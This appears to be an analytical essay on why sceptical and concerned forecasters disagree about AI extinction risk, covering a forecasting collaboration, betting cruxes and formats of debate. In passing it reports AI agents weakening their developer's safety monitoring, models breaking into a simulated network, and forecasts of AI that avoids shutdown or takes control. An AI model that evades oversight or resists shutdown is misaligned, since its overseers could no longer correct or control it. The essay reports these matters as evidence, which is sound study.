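The two groups described the case for low risk in much the same way. Both said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and that people would probably keep AI under control. They also described the case for high risk in largely the same terms, saying that AI is advancing fast, that alignment is hard, and that commercial and political incentives make developers careless. Both groups also mentioned instrumental convergence.

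The summaries did not match completely. The sceptics left out their opponents' point about how much has to go right for humanity to survive. The concerned group's main points did not include the sceptics' claim that 2100 is too soon for AI to become so dangerous, although a few individuals mentioned delays in putting new technology to use. The sceptics were much more likely than the concerned participants to say that people should be careful about an extreme danger even if it is improbable, which suggests that they found this argument more impressive.

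Seven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants still thought their opponents misunderstood them.

These results count strongly against the idea that the sceptics had not heard or followed the arguments. They are weaker evidence about the concerned group, whose members typically spent less than half as many hours on the project as the sceptics and did not get a matching list of sceptical reading. They also don't rule out Yudkowsky's explanation, since a person can summarise an argument accurately without the trained judgment supposed to make it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to achieve.

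### How to score a crux

The two groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, the answers to some questions about the near future should bring them together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for such questions. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for participants to answer in about ten minutes each, and developed four questions that took about an hour.

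For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers could then calculate each participant's probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, because the yes and no estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the participant's current estimate.

They then calculated the value of information, which is how much someone expects to learn from the answer. Suppose Ann puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks a certain question is equally likely to come out yes or no, and a yes would raise her estimate to 30 percent while a no would lower it to 10. If *q* is her present estimate and *p* is her estimate after an answer, the score for that answer is

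*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

A yes to Ann's question scores 0.028 and a no scores 0.037, so the question is worth 0.032 on average. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.500, which makes her question about 6.5 percent as valuable.

The next table compares it with a question about a rare and terrifying event.

| Question | Ann's chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no | Share of the oracle's value |
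|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 50% | 30% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Rare, terrifying event | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| Oracle | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The rare event would change Ann's mind far more if it happened, but it is a worse crux because she will probably learn very little by waiting for it. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. For example, the median sceptic would raise their forecast of AI catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. But the median sceptic put the chance of those incidents well below 1 percent.

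Each participant's own best question was worth a median of 5.3 percent of the oracle's value among the concerned participants and 9.5 percent among the sceptics. Several popular topics were worth nothing to the median member of either group. These included whether American economic growth would average at least 4 percent a year until 2030, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before using them.

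### Why the best question would close so little of the gap

Both sides can learn something from the answer to a question without moving closer to agreement. To find questions that would bring them closer, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, and calculated how much each pair should expect to disagree once they knew a question's answer. They call this the value of discrimination.

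The best question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This was the top question for 49 of the 121 pairs. The pair with the median result was a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
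|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A no, which both consider more likely, would bring them 3.5 points closer. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22 percent chance of a yes. Weighting the two possible gaps by that forecast gives an average of 21.7 points, about one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a narrowing of 1.2 points. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, found a reduction of 5.35 percent, and apparently converted that percentage back into points.

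Even this small narrowing depends on Blake's forecast. On Yael's probabilities alone, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she cannot consistently expect her own estimate to fall. If she did, she should lower it now, for the same reason that the sceptic on the call multiplied their own estimate by ten. She would expect convergence only if she gave some weight to Blake's view that a yes is unlikely.

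This rule also limits how far a sceptic can expect the answer to any question to change their mind. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can assign at most a 1 in 250 chance to learning something that would raise it to 25 percent, because 25 percent of 1/250 is already 0.1 percent. A sceptic who thought the next few years of news would probably bring them much closer to their opponents' view would be contradicting their own estimate.

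The groups did disagree about the near future. The median concerned participant gave METR's finding a 25 percent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent. But this doesn't seem to have caused their disagreement about catastrophe, because their estimates stayed far apart when they assumed the same answer. The concerned and sceptical medians for catastrophe were 25 and 1 percent if METR made the finding, and 22.8 and 0.1 percent if it didn't.

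On other questions, participants disagreed about which answer would indicate higher risk. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2 percent, and every sceptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. Yet across both groups, ten participants thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it made no difference. Vincent, a concerned participant, put the risk at 60 percent if the growth happened and about 14 percent if it did not, because an AI that could transform the economy could probably also destroy the world. Stella, another concerned participant, put it at 1 percent with the growth and about 20 percent without, because growth on that scale would mean that people had learned to control very powerful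 AI.

The organisers asked about only one question at a time. Several surprises together might change people's minds much more than any one alone, but nobody can simply add up the separate effects, because the events are related. The answers were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly incidents, their median estimate of the risk after a yes was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on it, their median was 17 percent, so the same event went from raising their estimates to lowering them. Concerned forecasters also often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some lowered theirs substantially during the study because of the political response.

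The study weakens the idea that the two sides differ mainly over the next few years, though a better set of questions might explain more of the disagreement. Opponents in the scientific projects described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* could run studies together and look at the results, while the forecasters could only agree on what to watch for and then wait.

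### Agreement over a thousand years

Most of the sceptics expected AI to keep advancing. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent.

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, AI causing the population to fall below half its 2023 level, and AI making life so bad that people in the typical country would rate it below 4 out of 10. The typical country's rating in recent years was about 5.7.

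| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100 percent. The last row implies a total risk of 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics, much closer than their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group expected almost all of the danger to come this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

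The agreement comes partly from the longer period and partly from the wider list. The concerned group's final median was 167 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times theirs for the wider list over the same period, so the list explains most of the change in the ratio. In percentage points, however, the wider list increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period reduces it, to 10.

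The two groups may also disagree about what would go wrong, despite their similar totals. For the years before 2100, the concerned group's highest figure for any bad outcome was 12 percent, for a powerful AI intentionally killing everyone. The sceptics put that at about 0.02 percent. Their highest figure was 4 percent, for people using AI to make life miserable, for example by building a worldwide surveillance state. The survey had no question on how the later risk divided among these outcomes, so extinction may make up only a small part of the sceptics' 30 percent.

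Timing was still one of the clearest differences between the groups. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen. Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

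Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries to pass between AI that does almost all mental work and AI that runs the world. They thought a few important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would learn physical skills much more slowly than mental ones. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, either because it cost too much or because they had agreed not to. The concerned group put this chance at 4 percent. They replied that an AI could act through computers or persuade people to act for it, and that human-level AI would soon speed up its own development.

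The groups also disagreed about what a powerful AI would want. Blake asked who in their right mind would try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, since most live nowhere near people. Teshi, a concerned participant, made an argument that does not require the AI to have anything against people. Teshi expected AI to reshape the planet for its own purposes, as humans have done at the expense of other mammals.

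This is the best-supported of the study's explanations, but it is incomplete. Knowing that the sceptics expect the danger later and doubt that AI would aim at extinction does not explain why informed people who have read the same arguments differ by four centuries on when they expect AI to take charge.

The difference in timing may also affect some decisions less than it affects the forecasts. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way whether AI had a 1 percent or a 25 percent chance of killing 60 percent of humanity, since both risks were far too high.

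### Whose change of mind would count

Rosenberg and colleagues finally considered whether the groups had different worldviews beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that people would go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are. The sceptics also tended to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps, and several said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would worry them more.

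The researchers mostly inferred these differences from what people wrote, but they could measure whom each group trusted. Among the questions that will resolve by 2030, the most informative for the median sceptic was whether the typical superforecaster from the tournament would by then put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, among them Christiano, Ngo, Shah and Soares, would say that their estimates had halved. That would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25 to 6 percent but leave the median sceptic's unchanged.

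The researchers resampled the data to test how much the rankings depended on chance. The top ranking of the concerned group's question was robust, but the sceptics' question beat each of the others in only about three-quarters of the samples.

Participants probably meant that if people whose judgment they respected changed their minds, they would assume that something important had happened, not that they would copy those people's opinions. The answers therefore show that each side trusts its own experts to recognise important evidence more than it trusts the other side's. As in the example of the coin tosses, people who do not trust the reasoning behind an estimate have little reason to move towards it.

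It is harder to say whether this distrust caused the disagreement about AI or resulted from it. A sceptic who thinks alignment researchers are badly wrong about AI has good reason to ignore them on that subject, even if both share general standards of evidence. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* raised a related objection, that a preference for long theoretical arguments is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group applies it to other subjects too. If the group makes an exception for AI, the reader argued, the preference could be special pleading. The study's questions covered only AI, so its results cannot settle this.

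The same reader thought the concerned side should take its failure to persuade the superforecasters as a very strong sign that its argument was not good enough. The superforecasters were intelligent people with excellent records, and the reader thought they had little to lose by moving to 2 or 3 percent. The concerned participants had more reason to be biased, because their work would be among the most important in history if they were right. The reader would have drawn a different conclusion if the sceptics had all risen to 1 or 2 percent.

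The strength of this evidence depends on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to a question about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody has a comparable record over almost eighty years, so it was equally reasonable for the concerned participants to doubt that the superforecasters' record applied and for the superforecasters to doubt that the specialists had any record at all.

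## Whether the sides disagreed about anything that could be checked soon

People who distrust each other's judgment can still settle a dispute by waiting to see what happens, provided they expect different things. The two sides of the AI debate often expected much the same things over the next few years, even when their forecasts for the end of the century were far apart. They may have failed to agree partly because nothing that happened soon could be evidence for one side over the other.

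How much an event favours one theory over another depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if the first theory is true divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose Ann thinks AI will escape human control in the 2040s and Bob thinks it never will. A listener starts by giving each a 50 percent chance of being right.

| What happens next year | Chance if Ann is right | Chance if Bob is right | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new credence in Ann's theory |
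|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models do better on tests | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| Something neither expected | 5% | 5% | 1 | 50% |
| Something Ann thought twice as likely | 16% | 8% | 2 | 67% |

The second event might embarrass both of them, but it gives the listener no reason to prefer either theory.

### The search for a bet

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and their views seem different enough to bet on. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought the basic technology already existed in systems such as GPT-3, and that developers would scale it up over decades, with its effects growing gradually. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, the AGI would quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

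Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent part of their recorded discussion finding out why they did not disagree about anything that could be checked soon. Cotra compared AI with the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which flew long before aircraft changed the travel industry. On Christiano's view, she said, the equivalent moment for transformative AI had already passed without being a huge deal. Yudkowsky replied that the Wrights' plane flew and earlier machines had not. He said historians could fit the flight into a grand story about travel afterwards, but he doubted that anyone at the time could have used such a story to predict it.

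Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would both forecast the next few years from current trends, because each thought his own theory fitted the present world. He imagined pointing to a trend, hearing Christiano agree to bet on it, and protesting, "No that is MY trend". An observer in 2022 would have had trouble telling the two theories apart, because Yudkowsky's had business continuing as usual until the world abruptly started to end, while Christiano's had smooth growth continuing until it ended the world.

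Cotra proposed a bet on a basket of performance measures. Christiano would predict how much bigger models would improve on each, and Yudkowsky would bet that more than a certain number would beat the trend. Yudkowsky was nervous about how they would define a break in a trend. He also expected developers to aim at whatever measures people tracked, which would help keep those measures on trend. He thought people's sense of how intelligent a model seemed would be harder to fool, but much harder to bet on.

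He was more interested in bets where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, because if Christiano won those, it would show that his style of reasoning worked at all. He considered investing his $6,000 retirement account on Christiano's and Shulman's advice, so that he would notice if the account did well.

In a later log by Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky thought he might have found a result that falsified Christiano's view of modern AI. The program EfficientZero had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. But Yudkowsky had trouble finding how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, had needed, and without that figure it was hard to tell how far EfficientZero had departed from the trend.

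Yudkowsky also named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he was. One was the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but Yudkowsky could not win until the end was so close that there no longer seemed to be time for four years of growth. They disagreed about the final years before catastrophe, when a payment would be of little use.

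### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one disagreement that would be settled by the end of 2025: whether an AI would by then be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. In November 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more. Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, first thought 2025 was out of reach. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he settled on 8 percent for gold and 4 percent for solving the hardest problem.

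In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) explained in advance how he would score his bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so a gold medal would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. No gold medal would favour Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Both considered that outcome more likely, so the bet would probably produce almost no evidence for either of them.

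He also said that if he lost, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Each change would at least double the odds. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was a weak test of his general trust in trends, since automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in this one.

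A commenter thought that observers should change their views much less than the doubling implied, and Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, not their theories of AI. Another commenter believed that most people in deep learning would have put the chance of a gold medal above 16 percent. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. If many people expected a gold medal without sharing Yudkowsky's theory, a gold medal would be only weak evidence for it.

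In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. Each system solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that a prediction market on the bet had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming the result. Neither system solved the sixth problem, the hardest, so Christiano's 4 percent forecast held up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wrote in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the outcome was not entirely clear-cut.

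Shortly before the contest, Christiano gave his own explanation in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought people tend to overestimate how hard their own specialty is for a machine, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the claim he most disagreed with. But he said the main reason was that AI's public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had mostly worried that a conventional theorem prover would win gold in a year when the threshold was low, at 28 points or fewer, and he had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. The systems that won gold were language models, and the problem they failed to solve was a hard one in combinatorics.

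He had also asked Yudkowsky to say how he would judge the bet. Yudkowsky's main comment on the 2022 post was about the other predictions he had offered, and he did not list what a gold medal would show.

Outsiders also disagreed about what the medal meant. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything it had managed, so the contest gave AI little chance to show new abilities. Mowshowitz was more impressed by OpenAI's report that it had used a general-purpose model without tools. Both could be right, because the medal and the method are evidence about different things, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet only on the medal.

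### A day and a half looking for disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI might automate AI research. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", attended, as did Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, they spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were all surprised to find none. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) says the workshop lasted a day and a half.

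Opposed theories can fit the same early data. If AI does some share of AI research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes twice as fast when AI does 50 percent of the work, five times as fast at 80 percent and ten times as fast at 90 percent. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion thinks the share will keep rising towards 100 percent, while someone who expects a lasting bottleneck might think it will stop at 90. Both expect the same speed-ups until the share reaches 90 percent, when research is already moving ten times as fast.

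Toner and colleagues describe two further possibilities. Automation might spread while each improvement became so much harder to find that progress levelled off. Or people might keep discovering new kinds of research work that AI could not yet do, so that progress was rapid but humans remained central. Early on, both would also be hard to distinguish from an explosion.

The workshop also showed that people on each side could explain away evidence against their view. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI took over more research tasks, those who expected fast progress could see momentum, while those who expected slow progress could say that developers were automating the tasks that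 were easiest to describe and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not resolve the dispute, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

Debaters can make failed predictions harder to explain away by stating probabilities in advance. If Ann gives a 90 percent chance that AI will master the mouse within a year, and it does not, she loses credit however good her explanation is. If she gives no number, she can decide afterwards that the failure was always likely. But when predictions overlap, as when Ann and Bob both say 90 percent, writing the numbers down will not help anyone choose between them.

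The participants still thought better measurements were worth having. For example, researchers could check whether AI models need less data to learn an unfamiliar task as AI research becomes more automated. If they do, systems that are good at AI research may soon be good at much else. If they still need large amounts of data from every new field, society would have more time to respond. The two sides expect different answers, at least in the longer run.

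### Shared forecasts that events overtook

The two teams failed to find a disagreement, so their November 2025 statement listed forecasts they shared. Several were so cautious that they would be hard to contradict whatever happened. The teams thought it *possible* that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat human experts on every test of ability cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. By December 2026, AI had largely solved many of the older tests, which fits the first forecast.

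They also predicted that, in early 2029, strong AGI would probably not have arrived, people would still do most jobs, and AIs would not be able to "independently discover new science".

At the time, many mathematicians would have found that reasonable. In July 2025, after the Olympiad results, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Sixteen months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

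Two results from October 2026 are better tests of what AI can do independently than Alpöge's proof, because he guided that work for much of the way. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, with no human input. The algorithm refuted a conjecture that many results in computer science had assumed.

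On any ordinary reading, an algorithm that overturns a central conjecture is a discovery, so the forecast failed within a year, more than two years before the date it described. It could still be right in 2029 if "science" means deciding what to investigate and then running experiments, because people chose the problems and a proof needs no laboratory. But the forecast's wording doesn't restrict "science" in this way. The forecasts about jobs and strong AGI remain open.

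Both teams also expected that, until strong AGI arrived, AI would remain mostly a tool that could not work alone for long. Recent evidence casts doubt on that forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that by May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. According to IFP, a policy think tank, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees implies that their companies are close to fully automating AI research. The signatories can see systems that outsiders cannot, but this is still a prediction.

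Both teams were looking at the same recent models and the same unsolved weaknesses, so they could easily make the same mistake in their forecasts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem to readers who assume that opponents have checked each other's work.

It is less clear which team should lose more credit. The "AI 2027" team said they agreed with the forecasts for early 2029 "only barely", and thought strong AGI in 2027 was plausible, so they must have found early scientific discoveries by AI less surprising than Narayanan and Kapoor did. But neither team gave a probability, so nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio. If the "AI 2027" team had given such discoveries a 40 percent chance and Narayanan and Kapoor had given them 10 percent, the October results would favour the "AI 2027" team by four to one. If the figures had been 15 and 10 percent, the results would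 favour them by only 1.5 to one.

Narayanan and Kapoor can also reasonably reply that AI needs feedback from the real world, which takes time to collect. In their view, mathematics is unusual because a computer can check an answer at once, so fast progress there is weak evidence of how soon AI will run a hospital. They have also said that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

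Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who worked on "AI 2027", changed their forecasts in the wrong direction shortly before the surprises. In April 2025 their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they had changed these to 2030, 2035 and 2033, partly because of events in between. In mid-2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the team's timelines had become slightly shorter again.

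### Forecasters who did expect different things

Experts and superforecasters gave clearly different forecasts of AI progress in the 2022 tournament. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

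| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes favour the experts, who expected faster progress. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in their favour, but that assumes the outcomes were independent. Faster progress in language models drove all four, so the true figure is much lower.

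Over all 38 questions in the tournament, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts were further off than superforecasters about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

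The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk, so a reader cannot use their records so far to decide whom to believe about 2100. However, only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so people who judge AI progress well may still be better at judging its dangers.

The remaining questions may separate the groups further. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent. If he does affirm it, the result would favour the experts nine to one, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

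### Have demonstrations moved the sceptics?

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration would revise their estimates after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Some such demonstrations have now appeared. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were switched off and nobody was defending the network.

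These incidents fall short of what the sceptics were asked about. The question about AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down stays open until the end of 2030. Breaking into a network would help an AI do these things, but a sceptic could wait for evidence of all three together without being inconsistent.

The best evidence that opinions moved comes from a different, broader group. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them shrank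 by about half in nine months.

Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did, with a median of 2047 against 2050 if it comes this century. 80,000 Hours' review of earlier forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, though it considered none of them especially reliable. Forecasters have therefore converged more on how soon and how much AI will matter than the participants in the 2023 collaboration did on the risk after eight weeks of argument.

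But people can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to be more dangerous. About 70 percent of the superforecasters thought its effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of the experts. The institute's summary includes no forecast of extinction, and the panel answered before the demonstrations of late 2026. Among individual sceptics, Noah Smith raised his estimate after seeing what AI agents could do, while LeCun still saw nothing fundamentally new about AI in May 2026.

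The sceptics of 2023 mostly expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, so faster progress alone need not alarm them. But they expected AI to take charge only centuries later, and placed most of their estimated risk after 2100. If they now expect these changes much sooner, they should move some of that risk into this century. A sceptic who expects the changes sooner but has not raised their estimate of the risk by 2100 would have to explain why AI had also become safer.

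## Written, live and mediated debate compared

Until their forecasts diverge, opponents can only keep debating. They have done so in essays, on stage, in chat rooms, on podcasts and in a jointly drafted text, but nobody has randomly assigned them to these formats. The closest thing to a fair comparison is to follow Narayanan, who argued much the same case in four formats between November 2024 and November 2025.

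Narayanan first talked with Kokotajlo on Undark's podcast. In April 2025 he and Cotra published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation about how much warning people would get before AI became dangerous. Later that year he and Kapoor replied to Scott Alexander's essay criticising "AI as Normal Technology". In November they joined the "AI 2027" team in the statement of common ground. The table compares these and the other main records on the four outcomes that people tend to confuse.

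| Record and format | Change in participants' credences | Mutual understanding | Disagreement located | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008: blog posts | None reported | Partial | Whether rival AIs could copy improvements | No data |
| MIRI chats, 2021: live text with a moderator | Ngo moved about 15% of the way | Fair | What counts as evidence | No data |
| Forecasters, 2023: forum and moderated calls | Medians went from 25 to 20% and from 0.10 to 0.12% | Good | When the danger comes | No audience |
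| Toronto, 2023: stage debate | None reported | Poor | Hardly at all | Net shift of about 3 points |
| Kokotajlo and Narayanan, 2024: hosted podcast | None reported | Good | When AGI arrives | Both hosts shifted a little |
| Cotra and Narayanan, 2025: published conversation | None reported | Good | How much warning people will get | No data |
| Alexander and the reply, 2025: essays | None reported | Poor in places | The two sides named different cruxes | No data |
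| Joint statement, 2025: shared text | None reported | Good | What happens after strong AGI | No data |

The ratings for understanding are rough judgments based on what the participants wrote and said. Understanding still seems to differ a good deal between formats, but the participants' credences barely moved in any of them.

### Essays

Alexander wrote the AI Futures Project's response in mid-2025. He addressed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses in turn and quoted the passages he disputed, so readers can check whether he represented them fairly.

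Written debate gives the writer time to find evidence and readers time to look it up, as in Alexander's argument about how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a criminal will reoffend. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that worries about safety would keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Alexander answered that they were looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest would determine the speed of adoption. He cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said that this had happened mostly without their institutions' involvement. The Toronto speakers, with six minutes each to open, could present little evidence of this kind.

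Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the response "mostly talks past us". Their examples included his treatment of election forecasting and recursive self-improvement. They declined to answer him point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. They commented briefly on the speed of adoption, where he had raised a question that data could answer, and promised another essay on it.

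The two sides also used the word "gradual" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in the automation of AI research, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but pointed out that continuous change can still be steep, as with exponential growth or the face of Mount Everest. In a conversation, someone could have asked how steep a change each side had in mind. In writing, that question had to wait for the next essay, which was a refusal to continue the debate through essays.

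Written debate can show precisely where two sides disagree when both answer the same questions, as Carlsmith and Soares did with Carlsmith's six premises. No live debate on AI risk has shown this as precisely. Alexander and his opponents had no shared list of questions, so each side decided for itself what the dispute was about.

Written debate also leaves a lasting record. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on blogs, so readers could check years later what each had expected, including on points where Yudkowsky remembered his old position as somewhat better than it was.

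### Conversations

Cotra began by summarising Narayanan's view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. She said that AI systems have to fail in real use to learn, that people may not want to be the test subjects, and that programmers meanwhile write special code for unusual cases. Narayanan called this mostly correct, but took two sentences to add that AI could learn to handle the unusual cases if it did so inside real organisations.

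Cotra later made nearly the same point as Alexander about bold users. She said that replacing every job will take a long time because professions such as medicine and law are cautious, but that whoever misuses AI first could cause a disaster. Narayanan suggested that they discuss specific harms. Cotra asked whether he would support pausing AI development if a trial showed that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox, until people had fixed the problem.

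Narayanan hoped that tests would give earlier warning, and preferred to control the materials needed to make a virus. Cotra asked what should happen in the meantime if the warning came late. Narayanan said that "some version of a pause" could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and attackers could not simply use an equally capable open model, which anyone can download. Her question led him to move from general reluctance to a condition that they could both examine.

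Narayanan also said what would change his mind. It would be "a big shift" if, within a year or two, a general assistant could book flights and send emails reliably enough for him to want it. So would proof that AI companies were letting their systems lead teams and move large sums of money. Cotra thought such changes might happen inside the companies before outsiders noticed, but Narayanan expected the effects on everyone else to be gradual even then. They agreed that this was a key disagreement between them, whereas Alexander and his opponents had not agreed on what their key disagreements were.

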